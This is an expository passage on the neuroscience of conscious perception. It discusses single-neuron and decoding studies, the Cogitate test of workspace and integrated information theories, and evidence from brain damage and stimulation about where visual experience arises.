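Neurons in two areas on the inner side of the frontal lobe became active even earlier, 1,885 milliseconds before the report in rivalry and 131 milliseconds before it in the replay. These neurons fired the same way whichever picture was about to appear. They might help settle the conflict between the pictures, but their firing does not represent a face or a house, so it cannot be the neural correlate of seeing either one in Chalmers's sense.

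Vanhoyland and colleagues found that neurons in three of their arrays signalled the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed a button. They had no matching replay, so they could not determine how much of this time the patients needed to respond. In the experiment by Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues, the mixed period between one picture and the next lasted 1.7 seconds on average. A patient who waited until the new picture was complete could therefore press the button more than a second after starting to see it. Vanhoyland and colleagues warn that different instructions may explain why their signal came earlier than in other studies.

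If some of this activity does come before the experience, that early activity could be a cause of the experience but not part of it. The same neurons keep firing after the switch, though, so a neuron that helps cause the experience of seeing a face might still be active half a second later, and that later activity could be part of the experience.

### Touches that go unfelt

Two experiments on touch show other roles neurons can play. In *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025) recorded from the thalamus and the subthalamic nucleus, a small cluster of cells beneath it, in patients who were awake during brain surgery for Parkinson's disease or tremor. During the recordings, a device vibrated against the patient's palm so faintly that the patient felt it about half the time. Patients waited before saying whether they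 had felt it, so that the movements of speaking would not affect the comparison between felt and unfelt vibrations.

Eight of the 35 neurons fired differently depending on whether the patient felt the vibration. Six of the eight fired more when the patient missed it. This extra firing cannot be the feeling of a vibration, but it distinguishes felt from missed vibrations as well as the opposite pattern would. The subthalamic nucleus tends to inhibit the cortex, so Pereira and colleagues suggest that its neurons raise the amount of evidence the brain needs before a person feels anything. If so, the neurons would affect whether the person has the experience without encoding its content.

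Stockart and colleagues also describe a participant with electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, where neurons responded more to vibrations the participant felt than to ones the participant missed. The neurons still fired more for stronger vibrations when the participant did not have to report anything, so reporting is unlikely to explain all of their activity. But a stronger vibration also sends stronger signals from the hand, whether or not the participant feels it.

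### Replies from the single-neuron theories

Barlow held that perception corresponds to the firing of a few selective neurons. The attentional blink experiment shows that such neurons can fire for a picture the person does not see. Barlow's fifth dogma, which links faster firing to greater certainty, suggests a reply. Weak firing might represent a face as possibly present, and perhaps people experience only what their neurons represent as nearly certain.

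This reply works only if there is a reason why experience begins at one firing rate and not another. In the invented example, thresholds of 15 and 30 both yield true information from the same cell. Dehaene can say that the higher threshold matters because only strong activity ignites the workspace. But then the experience depends on what the firing sets off elsewhere in the brain, which Barlow's doctrine leaves out.

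Edwards's proposal is harder to test with these methods, because the electrodes detect a neuron's spikes, not the input where Edwards locates experience. A cell that never fires for a suppressed face may still receive signals about it. Edwards would therefore have to explain why the person doesn't experience the face, perhaps by saying that the conscious cells receive signals only from neurons that have stopped responding to it. Hesse and Tsao's results complicate this explanation, because many of the cells that follow the percept also carry information about the suppressed picture.

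Another theory gives single neurons a more limited role. According to *How a (sub)Cellular Coincidence Detection Mechanism Featuring Layer-5 Pyramidal Cells May Help Produce Various Visual Phenomena*, a person becomes conscious of something only if two kinds of input to the same pyramidal cell coincide. Signals from the senses arrive near the cell body, and slower signals from elsewhere arrive at the far end of the cell's long upper branch. A masked picture would go unseen because its signals fade before the slower ones arrive, and by then the mask is driving the cells. If this theory is right, an unseen picture should still evoke a few spikes.

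Recording spikes alone cannot test this theory. Experimenters would have to record from both ends of the same cell while a person or animal sees a picture on some trials and misses it on others. If the two inputs coincided just as often when the picture went unseen, the theory would be wrong. A similar recording might help test Edwards's theory, but it would have to cover a cell's inputs in enough detail to show whether they include everything the person experiences and exclude the suppressed picture.

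### Replies from the vehicle theories

Zeki can accept that the firing of some neurons in an area does not follow the percept, because he already says that only some groups of cells there relate directly to what people see. But in the monkeys' face patches, researchers could not identify such a group by looking for cells that carry only the percept, because the cells that follow the percept also carry information about the suppressed picture. Zeki would have to say that the experience depends on how those cells fire.

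O'Brien and Opie think this anyway, because they identify an experience with a stable pattern across a whole network. They can say that the network in Hesse and Tsao's experiment was in one pattern, which represented the picture the monkey saw. A program could extract the hidden picture from slight differences in that pattern, but on their view the pattern still wouldn't explicitly represent the hidden picture. The late, scattered spikes for missed pictures would not count against their view if those spikes never formed a stable pattern.

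The second reply depends on what counts as stable. In the lateral occipital cortex, only 7 out of 37 neurons kept firing above their resting rate throughout the second that a patient saw a face. Yet a program could distinguish the face from the place for the whole second using recordings from three of the four arrays tested. If stability requires steady firing from most of the neurons involved, even the pattern for a clearly visible face may not count as stable. O'Brien and Opie could answer that the network passed through several shorter stable patterns during that second. They would then need a definition of stability that includes these patterns but excludes the response to a missed picture.

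A more decisive experiment would record from many neurons in the same network while a person sees a face on some trials and misses it on others. The researchers would define stability in advance and look for missed faces that produced a pattern as strong, stable and similar to the usual one as seen faces do. A few such cases could be mistakes or lapses of memory. If such cases were common, and also occurred in a no-report experiment, O'Brien and Opie could keep their theory only by claiming that people have many experiences they know nothing about. If they never occurred, defenders of the network position could still argue that a pattern becomes stable only when other areas respond to it. Testing that would require recording from those areas at the same time, which Vanhoyland and colleagues could not do.

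## Does information in a brain area show that experience arises there?

While the woman looks at her friend, a computer program could probably detect from recordings of her visual cortex that she is seeing a face. It might also detect this from recordings of her prefrontal cortex. Much of the dispute over where visual experience arises has been about which areas allow this kind of decoding.

### How a decoder reads a pattern

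Most decoders are linear readouts, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. A computer finds the weights from recordings that experimenters have labelled with the picture the person was looking at. If the decoder is then right more often than chance on new recordings, those recordings contain information about the picture.

A pattern across several sites can carry information that no single site does. Suppose experimenters record the strength of activity at two sites on four trials:

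| Picture | Site A | Site B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Face | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Object | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Object | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Activity at the two sites rises and falls together, perhaps because the person is more alert on some trials. No threshold at either site separates faces from objects, and the average across the two sites is the same for faces and objects. But a decoder that subtracts one site's activity from the other's and uses a threshold of zero classifies all four pictures correctly.

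Adding sites also reduces the effect of noise. If a decoder can choose correctly between two pictures 54 percent of the time using one site, it can reach 84 percent using 100 such sites with independent noise, and about 98 percent using 400. Decoding accuracy therefore depends on the recording method as well as on the brain.

In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues compared patterns of this kind using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue. People looked at faces, houses, cats, chairs and other things. The researchers could tell which category people were looking at from the pattern across the lower temporal lobe, even when they left out the cubes that responded most strongly to that category. Information about faces was therefore also present outside the places that seemed to specialise in them.

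Brain areas send signals to one another, so we should expect information about one picture to turn up in many of them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that information about a stimulus cannot increase along a chain of causes. So if experience arose wherever there was the most information about the stimulus, it would arise in the retina.

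Information can also be present in a brain area without experience. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* describes decoders that learned to identify the category of pictures people saw, and could then do the same for pictures people did not see, using activity in the visual, parietal or prefrontal cortex. Unless people had glimpsed many of the supposedly unseen pictures, decoding a face from an area at the front or back of the brain is not enough to show that the experience of a face arises there.

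### Looking for the best match

In 2009 the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes proposed a stricter test. Researchers would look for the area whose information best matches a person's experience, rather than for any area that carries information about what the person sees.

Kozuch and Kok (2026), in *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, develop this idea for one part of vision, the arrangement of hues and brightnesses across the visual field. They would list the colour a person experiences in each small region of the field, make a similar list of the colours that a brain area represents, and compare the two lists in three ways:

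- **Region.** The area must represent colours everywhere that the person sees them. An area that covers only the centre of the field cannot account for colours seen further out.
- **Grain.** The area must represent colours in as much detail as the person sees, and no more. If someone sees patches as small as 0.1 square degrees, an area that distinguishes only patches of 0.5 square degrees is too coarse, and one that distinguishes patches of 0.05 is too fine.
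- **Colour.** The area must represent the colours the person sees, even when an illusion makes them differ from the colours on the screen.

Experimenters could measure the grain of experience by gradually removing detail from a picture until people notice the difference. To test colour, they can use illusions, such as one in which colour seems to spread over a surface that has none. Researchers detected this illusory surface in activity from higher visual areas but not from V1 or V2, which counts against V1 and V2 as the basis of that experience. However, other researchers found that illusory shapes increased activity in V1.

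Kozuch and Kok treat a match between an area's information and the experience as necessary, but not sufficient, for the area to be the basis of that experience. An area that kept an accurate copy of the scene for memory might match the experience perfectly without being its basis. The method is therefore better at excluding areas than at identifying the right one.

### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest experiment on whether experience arises in the front or the back of the cortex, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Beforehand, defenders of the two theories, including Tononi and Dehaene, agreed with neutral researchers on predictions and on what would count as failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

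The researchers used fMRI with 120 of the 256 participants and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in or on their brains. fMRI is slow but shows fairly precisely where activity occurs, while MEG is fast but less precise about location. Electrodes are fast and precise, but they record only near where doctors have placed them.

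Participants saw clear pictures one at a time, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each showed a face, an object, a letter or a meaningless letter-like symbol, facing left, right or forwards. In some blocks, participants pressed a button when they saw a particular face or object, so letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, the targets were a particular letter and symbol, so faces and objects were irrelevant. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

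IIT's defenders expected the back of the cortex to maintain the content of an experience for as long as the experience lasted. Defenders of the workspace theory expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the blank screen would be the new content of experience. Between the bursts, they expected the brain to store the picture without sustained activity.

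| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Adding the front does not improve decoding from the back | Passed |
| Workspace | The front carries both the category and the orientation of a picture | Category yes, orientation mostly no |
| IIT | The back carries content for as long as the picture lasts | Passed for category, but orientation faded |
| Workspace | The front responds when the picture appears and when it disappears | Failed, with no response at the end |
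| IIT | Lower and higher visual areas stay synchronised throughout | Failed |
| Workspace | The front briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects | Failed on the planned measure, but an extra analysis supported it |

For the decoding analysis, the researchers pooled electrodes from 29 patients, 583 at the back and 576 in the prefrontal cortex. They trained a decoder to distinguish faces from objects when these were irrelevant to the task and tested it when they were relevant. Chance accuracy was 50 percent. With the electrodes at the back, the decoder was right more than 95 percent of the time for roughly as long as the picture was shown, but with those in the prefrontal cortex, it was right about 70 percent of the time, and only at around 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. In the fMRI data, accuracy was about 75 percent at the back and about 60 percent in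 the prefrontal cortex.

The difference between the back and front of the brain was sharper for orientation. When small groups of trials were averaged, a decoder using electrodes at the back identified which way a face was pointing about 95 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Neither the electrodes nor fMRI revealed this information at the front. Decoding from MEG at the front was only 35 percent accurate, and that signal may have leaked from the back.

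Adding data from the front of the brain to data from the back did not improve decoding, and sometimes made it worse. This result fits both IIT and global workspace theory, because workspace neurons are supposed to broadcast information that other areas already have.

Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain kept responding for as long as the picture lasted, including 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Even so, the overall pattern of activity there carried information about the picture's category throughout. Information about which way a face was pointing disappeared after half a second, although the face was still on the screen. IIT's defenders need to explain how people continued to see the face's orientation.

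The workspace theory predicted that electrodes at the front of the brain would respond both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Of the 655 electrodes there, 123 responded when the picture appeared, but none responded at both times. Poor sensitivity probably does not explain this result, because the researchers found the predicted pattern in some visual areas.

The planned test of synchrony supported neither theory. An extra analysis, which measured whether signals in two areas grew stronger and weaker together, found brief links between the front of the brain and the areas for faces and objects. Links with V1 and V2 were also brief, contrary to IIT. But the patients had only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so this part of the experiment was a weaker test of IIT than of the workspace theory.

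### How the two camps replied

Defenders of each theory wrote their own interpretation of the results. IIT's defenders saw the sustained information at the back of the cortex as support for the claim that this region is enough for visual experience. They attributed the missing synchrony to the small number of electrodes in early visual areas.

Dehaene and other defenders of the workspace theory emphasised the brief burst of information at the front of the brain and its links with visual areas. To explain the missing second burst, they suggested that people may have recognised an irrelevant picture and then started thinking about something else before it disappeared. This would save the theory, but it implies that people stopped being conscious of a picture while looking straight at it. Block (2024), in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, objects that people report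 seeing such pictures the whole time. Defenders of the theory would then be using brain recordings to overrule the kind of reports it was first meant to explain.

The positive results at the back of the cortex do not favour IIT over other theories that locate visual experience there. Lamme would also expect them, and O'Brien and Opie could say that the sustained patterns are the experiences. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* suggests that the more important lesson is about measurement, partly because several theories make the same prediction about the front of the cortex.

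The participants also saw every picture in the experiment, so there were no unseen pictures for comparison. Ferrante and colleagues chose clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on weak signals. This makes the failed predictions more informative, but the successful ones are less informative because activity that lasts as long as a picture may reflect processing of the picture and not the experience of it.

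### Comparing seen with unseen faces

In *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, Stockart, Msheik and colleagues (2025) showed faint faces to 29 patients with electrodes in their brains. In the first experiment, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, and the researchers used the recorded activity to train decoders to distinguish seen from unseen faces. For every region tested, these decoders also worked in a second experiment, in which patients waited before answering.

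In a third experiment, patients did not report anything. The researchers showed faces at two strengths and assumed that the patients would see the stronger ones more often. Decoders trained on the earlier reports could distinguish strong from weak faces using activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

This is good evidence that the signal in the ventral visual cortex does not come from reporting, but weaker evidence that the signal is the experience, because a stronger face stimulus also causes more unconscious processing. The failure to decode from frontal cortex is harder to interpret. A decoder trained on data from people pressing buttons may have relied on frontal activity connected with the response and missed a smaller signal connected with seeing.

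fMRI has given a different picture. In the experiment that used people's eyes and pupils to infer whether they saw faces, Kronemer (2022) found increased activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex even without reports, as well as in visual areas and the thalamus. Many of these regions belong to networks for attention and arousal. Their activity may accompany seeing without representing what the person sees.

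Recordings from the ventral visual cortex also conflict with one another. Stockart and colleagues review an experiment in which seeing a clear version of a picture first made patients more likely to report its faint version. Making the faint picture stronger increased activity at six of seven selective sites, but seeing the clear version first did not increase it at any of them. The experimenters concluded that this activity was not a correlate of experience. In another experiment, activity in the fusiform gyrus, which contains the fusiform face area, tracked people's ratings of how visible a face was more closely than the strength of the face. Both results could be right if earlier exposure changes what people are willing to report but not what they see.

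### A gate in the thalamus

Seeing a face may depend on a brain area that carries no information about faces. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings from seven patients with electrodes in the intralaminar nuclei, small groups of cells inside the thalamus. About 250 milliseconds after a faint face appeared, the voltage there changed only if the patient reported seeing the face.

Another group recorded from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of five patients who looked at faint striped patterns and waited before reporting whether they had seen them. Activity in the thalamus began to differ between seen and unseen patterns about 200 milliseconds after they appeared. The difference was earliest and strongest in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, and signals then travelled from these nuclei to the prefrontal cortex, not in the other direction. The researchers proposed that these nuclei act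 as a gate that lets some stimuli into consciousness.

If so, a decoder could use activity in the thalamus to predict whether the woman sees something, but not whether it is a face. The thalamus would then help explain why she has the experience, but not why it is an experience of her friend. The patients still had to report what they saw, so the signal may also have been related to that task.

### Pointers and bored monkeys

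Block argues that decoding from the prefrontal cortex shows both too much and too little. It shows too much because neither the workspace theory nor theories in which the brain must monitor its own perceptions require the prefrontal cortex to hold a copy of what a person sees. The prefrontal cortex might instead hold a "pointer" to activity in the visual cortex, as a computer can store a document's address rather than a second copy. If someone asked the woman which way her friend was facing, her brain would use the pointer to retrieve the answer.

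Distributed coding makes this proposal more plausible. If each orientation had its own neurons, pointers to different orientations would have to pick out different neurons, so an experimenter could decode the orientation from the pointer. But if the same neurons represent every orientation by different patterns, one pointer could work for all of them. The workspace theory could then be consistent with the failure to decode orientation in the Cogitate experiment. It would still need to explain why there was so little activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, leaving nothing to point to.

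Decoding what a person or animal sees from activity in a brain area does not show that the experience arises there, because the activity may reflect thoughts about what they see. In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) recorded from monkeys during binocular rivalry, with patterns moving in a different direction in each eye. The monkeys' eye movements indicated which pattern they saw. The researchers could decode the direction of that pattern from the prefrontal cortex even though the monkeys had no task. Block replies that a monkey with nothing else to do may notice or categorise the movement, and that the decoder may be detecting this thought. He calls this the bored monkey problem.

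Critics doubted that bored animals would have the same thoughts on every trial. Block answers that such thoughts could be automatic, and supports this with an experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues. The experimenters played faint vowels to people and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The listeners identified the vowels in some sessions and did something else, such as arithmetic, in others. Near the threshold of hearing, a vowel either caused widespread activity or did not, with few cases in between. The same pattern appeared when nobody had to report the vowels, and the activity still included part of the prefrontal cortex.

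The experimenters sometimes asked people in the second kind of session what was on their minds. People were more likely to answer "the sound" after widespread activity, but they did so only 19 percent of the time overall and 33 percent of the time for the clearest vowels. Yet when their task was to identify the vowels, they could identify some of the ones they rarely mentioned about 95 percent of the time. Block suggests that people heard these vowels in the background while thinking about something else, and that the widespread activity came from thinking about the sound.

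The experiment shows that activity at the front of the brain could reflect thought, but it does not show that people heard the vowels they failed to mention. Dehaene can say that they did not hear them, because their attention was on the arithmetic. He and Lamme disagree in the same way about the friend who walks past unnoticed.

### When a decoder finds nothing

Failing to decode information from a brain area does not show that the information is absent. Suppose one prefrontal neuron fires 30 times a second when a face points left and 10 times when it points right, and its neighbour does the opposite. An electrode that picks up both neurons records 40 spikes a second either way. If neurons that respond alike sit together in the visual cortex but are intermingled with others in the prefrontal cortex, this kind of electrode will reveal which way the face points only in the visual cortex.

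Each electrode in the Cogitate experiment picked up a large population of neurons, so the decoding accuracies give only a minimum for the information present. Distinguishing faces from objects requires one bit if the two are equally common. A decoder that is right 95 percent of the time shows that the activity carries at least 0.71 bits, and one that is right 70 percent of the time shows at least 0.12. A better decoder or finer electrodes might find more information in either area.

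For this reason, Kozuch and Kok think that failing to find detailed colours in the prefrontal cortex would be weaker evidence than failing to find them in the visual cortex. Prefrontal neurons often have mixed selectivity, and neighbouring neurons do not form as orderly a map of the visual field. But the colours could also be missing because the prefrontal cortex represents only a few abstract facts that matter for the current task, in which case it could not contain everything the woman sees. Recordings from single neurons would help to decide between these explanations. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where such recordings are easier to make.

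### Information the brain may not use

Even when a decoder succeeds, the brain may not use the information. Activity from one area can spread to another that has no role in seeing faces. An experimenter recording from the second area could detect a face, even though losing that information there would change nothing else in the brain.

Researchers often use linear decoders because a single neuron could in principle do the same calculation. This makes it plausible that the brain can extract the information, but does not show that it does. Pohl and colleagues recommend checking whether the activity also predicts behaviour. For example, when monkeys judged the orientation of the same stimulus many times, random changes in V1 activity predicted their judgements. Changing the activity directly gives the best evidence, since two areas may vary together only because a third affects both.

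Dehaene holds that information is conscious only if other brain areas could use it, whereas O'Brien and Opie hold that a pattern can be an experience without affecting anything else. Showing that the brain uses some information would not settle their disagreement, because the brain also uses a great deal of information unconsciously.

### Does a pattern have a meaning without a reader?

A decoder also depends on labels that experimenters supply. One computer program can read a string of ones and zeros as a picture, while another reads the same string as music. If brain patterns were like this, decoding would show how the experimenter's program interprets a pattern, not what the pattern means to the woman.

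In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) argues that experience cannot depend on an outside reader in this way. If a brain state is the experience of a red square, reading it differently could not make it the experience of a green triangle. Lässig suggests that the relations among neurons fix what each one represents, and measures ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains once those relations are known. The ambiguity is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, if a neuron could equally well stand for any of ten digits, and zero if its relations leave only one possibility.

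To test this, Lässig trained small artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each stood for, using only the similarities between their incoming connections. A program compared all 3,628,800 possible orders with the average similarities in five networks whose labels were known. With ordinary training, it identified 38 percent of the neurons correctly, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. It identified all of them in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

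The relations matter because a single similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions. Knowing only the similarity between 3 and 8 doesn't reveal which neuron is which. With more neurons, the pattern of similarities becomes asymmetric enough to identify each one. A similar principle underlies O'Brien and Opie's idea that an experience gets its character from its position among other possible patterns.

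However, the program still relied on the fact that the networks recognised digits, and it got the names of the digits from labelled networks. Lässig acknowledges the first limitation but expects that a more general decoder could infer the context from the network itself. The experiment therefore shows that relations can identify a neuron's role within a known family of networks, but it doesn't show that relations alone give the neuron a meaning. The experiment also used connections, which stay much the same whether the woman is looking at her friend or sleeping without dreams. Connections might determine what a pattern of activity would represent, but whether she experiences it must depend on something about the activity itself.

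### Results that would separate the theories

Comparing a network's patterns for seen and missed pictures would test O'Brien and Opie's theory. If experimenters also recorded from single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the same experiment could test the workspace theory. They would not ask participants for reports on most trials and would give them something else to think about.

If the visual cortex produced the same lasting pattern whether or not people saw the picture, and only the prefrontal activity differed, the result would favour the workspace theory. If instead the visual cortex pattern always differed between seen and unseen pictures, while the prefrontal cortex contained neither the content nor anything that could serve as a pointer to it, the result would be strong evidence against the theory. Its defenders would first have to say what a pointer looks like in recordings, since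 otherwise almost any prefrontal activity could count as one.

Separating the theories that favour the back of the brain requires comparing how long a pattern of activity lasts with how long visual areas exchange signals. If the pattern and the experience both lasted a second but the exchange stopped after a tenth of a second, O'Brien and Opie could accept the result, but IIT's defenders could not easily do so. The Cogitate experiment found something like this, but there were too few electrodes in V1 and V2 to be sure.

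The hardest part is establishing that someone saw a picture while thinking about something else. Asking may draw the person's attention to the picture, but without asking, experimenters have to rely on an indirect sign such as eye movements. Changing one area's activity while keeping the picture the same would at least show whether people's reports depend on that area.

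## What damage and stimulation change

Recordings don't show whether the woman's experience of her friend's face depends on the activity an electrode picks up. Damage and stimulation test this more directly, because they remove or add activity and researchers can see what changes. The four positions imply different results.

If Barlow is right, a person should stop seeing a thing when most of the cells that represent its features die, and should seem to see it when something stimulates those cells. Edwards and Sevush expect the death of a few conscious cells to change nothing, because other cells have the same experience. According to Zeki, and to O'Brien and Opie, losing the area or network that codes a particular content of experience should remove only that content, and stimulating that area or network should produce it.

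Defenders of the network position disagree about how brain damage should affect experience. Lamme and the proponents of IIT expect people to go on seeing without a prefrontal cortex. According to workspace theory, losing enough long-range neurons should impair awareness of everything at once, and disturbing them should disturb whatever the person is conscious of. But *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) describes consciousness as the product of widespread activity in the cortex and thalamus, so a workspace theorist need not consider any one frontal area essential. Dennett and Kinsbourne would be surprised by damage that took away the experience of a face but left intact everything else the brain does with information about the face.

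### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where in the cortex a rat stores what it has learned. He trained rats in mazes, removed anywhere from a small patch to more than half of the cortex, and counted the errors they made afterwards. Errors increased with the amount removed, most steeply in the hardest maze, and the location of the damage made little difference. Lashley concluded that the cortex works as a whole in such tasks and that its efficiency depends on how much of it remains, a principle he called "mass action".

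Lashley's maze results did not justify such a general principle. A rat finds its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. Suppose ten areas of cortex each supply a tenth of the information it needs. If any three are removed, the rat loses three tenths of that information, so its errors depend on how much cortex is gone and not on which part, even though each area supplies different information. Tasks that rely on one sense gave a different result. Lashley found that rats without a visual cortex could no longer tell shapes apart, although rats with a small remnant of it still could.

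The results in rats therefore fit the arrangement that Hinton and colleagues later expected, in which the brain has specialised regions and each region uses a distributed code. They provide less evidence about experience, because a rat that takes a wrong turn may have forgotten the maze but still see it as it did before.

### Scattered losses and the loss of an area

A distributed code can survive the death of many neurons and still fail completely when one area goes. Suppose an area has 400 neurons, and the firing of each depends slightly on whether the woman is looking at red or green. Their noise is independent, and a readout that uses only one of them is right 54 percent of the time. As neurons die, the accuracy of a readout that uses all the remaining ones falls slowly at first, provided that its threshold adjusts to their number:

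| Neurons left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 400 | 98% |
| 360 | 97% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 40 | 74% |
| 0 | 50% (chance) |

Suppose the brain has 100 areas of 400 neurons, each for a different kind of content. If 400 of the 40,000 neurons die at random, each area loses about four, and the readout for colour is still right about 98 percent of the time. If all 400 neurons in the colour area die instead, the brain can no longer distinguish red from green, but nothing else changes.

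Ageing is more like losing neurons at random, while a stroke is more like losing a whole area, because it kills neighbouring cells together. A person can therefore lose neurons for decades without noticing, then suddenly lose all colour vision from a stroke. Both facts are consistent with distributed representation, because a code can be spread over many cells within one area of the brain.

### What people lose

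Brain damage in people rarely follows anatomical boundaries, but some losses are strikingly specific:

| Damage | Mainly lost | Largely kept |
|---|---|---|
| V5, on both sides | Seeing movement | Colour and shape |
| The region of V4 | Colour | Shape and movement |
| Fusiform cortex, especially on the right | Recognising faces | Seeing that something is a face |
| Medial temporal lobe, on both sides | New memories of events | Perception |
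| Small sites in the upper brainstem or central thalamus | All signs of consciousness | Some reflexes |
| Cerebellum | Smooth, accurate movement | Nearly all experience |

In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman with damage on both sides of the brain around V5. She could see colours and shapes, but tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she could not see it rising in the cup. A car would seem far away and then suddenly very near.

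Damage to V1 can have nearly the opposite effect. *Area V5* (Zeki, 2015) describes soldiers George Riddoch examined after gunshot wounds to V1 in the First World War had left part of their visual field blind. They could still consciously see movement there. Most neurologists ignored this finding for decades because they believed V1 was the only visual area. Zeki attributes the soldiers' ability to see movement to signals that reach V5 without passing through V1. These signals arrive after about 30 milliseconds, compared with about 60 by the usual route, and seem to matter most for fast movement, which is the kind these patients can see, though their experience of it is poor.

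V1 therefore seems unnecessary for at least some visual experience, which supports Zeki's theory that activity in V5 can be conscious without contributions from an earlier or later stage. But V5 could still exchange signals with other visual areas, as Lamme's theory requires, and send signals to the frontal cortex, as Dehaene's requires.

In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back*, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) list many other specific losses after damage towards the back of the brain. Some patients can see only one object at a time, and others no longer understand speech. People who lose colour vision this way are sometimes unaware of the change, at least when the loss is severe.

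People whose eyes fail in adulthood can still dream in colour, but people with damage around V4 often dream in black and white. So the damaged area does more than pass on signals from the eyes. But it might still be a cause of colour experience rather than a constituent of it, if some later area depends on its signals in both dreams and waking life.

The loss of face recognition is harder to interpret. Someone with this condition may look at an old friend and see two eyes, a nose and a mouth without knowing whose they are. The person may have lost the visual experience of that face's particular look, or only the link between the look and the memory of the friend.

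Damage to the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found, provides evidence about what these cells do. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of this region on both sides from Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of events, but he could see, hold a conversation and recognise people from his past. If seeing a familiar person consisted in the firing of concept cells in this region, the operation should have changed what he saw much more than it did. Some of these cells may have survived, because part of his hippocampus remained, but his case fits the suggestion by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that they link what a person has perceived to memory.

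Damage to a few cubic centimetres of the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma, whereas a few people have grown up without a cerebellum and report ordinary experiences. But an intact brainstem is not enough for consciousness. Boly and colleagues point out that people with widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus can be in a vegetative state, awake but without any sign of awareness, while their brainstem is still active.

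Boly and colleagues also cite a study of head injuries in which 98 percent of the patients who were still in a vegetative state after a year had damage to the rear part of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres between the two hemispheres. Frontal damage did not predict who would recover. They take this as evidence that consciousness depends on the back of the cortex. But some patients with epilepsy have remained conscious after surgeons cut the entire band, so damage there is more likely to be a sign of wider injury than the reason the patients with head injuries were unconscious.

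### How much frontal cortex was missing?

Damage to the front of the cortex seldom removes a specific content of experience. Boly and colleagues argue that people can even lose the prefrontal cortex on both sides and stay fully conscious. Their best-known example is Patient A, who had surgery on both frontal lobes and whom the neurologist Richard Brickner described in 1936 and 1952. Patient A once toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Another patient, K.M., scored better on an intelligence test after an operation that Boly and colleagues call a near-complete removal of the prefrontal cortex. In another case, an iron spike pierced the frontal lobes of a young man who later married, worked and raised two children, and never complained of trouble with perception.

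Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau challenged this account in a companion article. In images of Patient A's brain, they saw that large parts of the right prefrontal cortex remained. K.M.'s doctors, Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield, had reported removing about a third of the frontal lobes. Since the frontal lobes also contain areas for movement, the share of the prefrontal cortex removed must have been larger than a third, but the doctors' diagram shows that several prefrontal areas remained. These cases show that people can do without much of the prefrontal cortex, but not that they can do without all of it.

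Knight had also examined patients with large, nearly complete damage to the outer sides of both prefrontal lobes. Many of them seemed cut off from the world and unaware of it. Researchers rarely publish such cases in detail, because the patients cannot take part in formal tests. Odegaard and colleagues say that people with damage to both occipital lobes, by contrast, may be blind but are still alert and interested in their surroundings.

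But an unresponsive patient may still be conscious. Damage to the inner side of the frontal lobes can leave people motionless and silent while their eyes follow a visitor. Boly and colleagues report that those who recover typically say they were conscious all along but had no will to respond. Knight's patients had damage in a different place, so the same may not be true of them. Unless some of them recover and describe what it was like, we cannot tell from their behaviour whether they lacked experience or initiative.

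Smaller injuries allow better experiments. In a 2009 experiment by Del Cul and colleagues, people with frontal damage needed slightly more favourable conditions to see a picture shown for 16 milliseconds before a mask. The damage affected what they said they saw more than how well they performed the task. Odegaard and colleagues think this suggests that the prefrontal cortex contributes to experience. Boly and colleagues stress that the patients still saw the pictures, and infer that the frontal cortex only adjusts activity elsewhere.

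Most people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues found that this relation was up to 50 percent weaker in patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex when they judged what they saw, but not when they judged what they remembered. The patients may have had a less definite experience, or they may have seen normally and judged their own seeing badly. Only the first explanation would help to locate experience.

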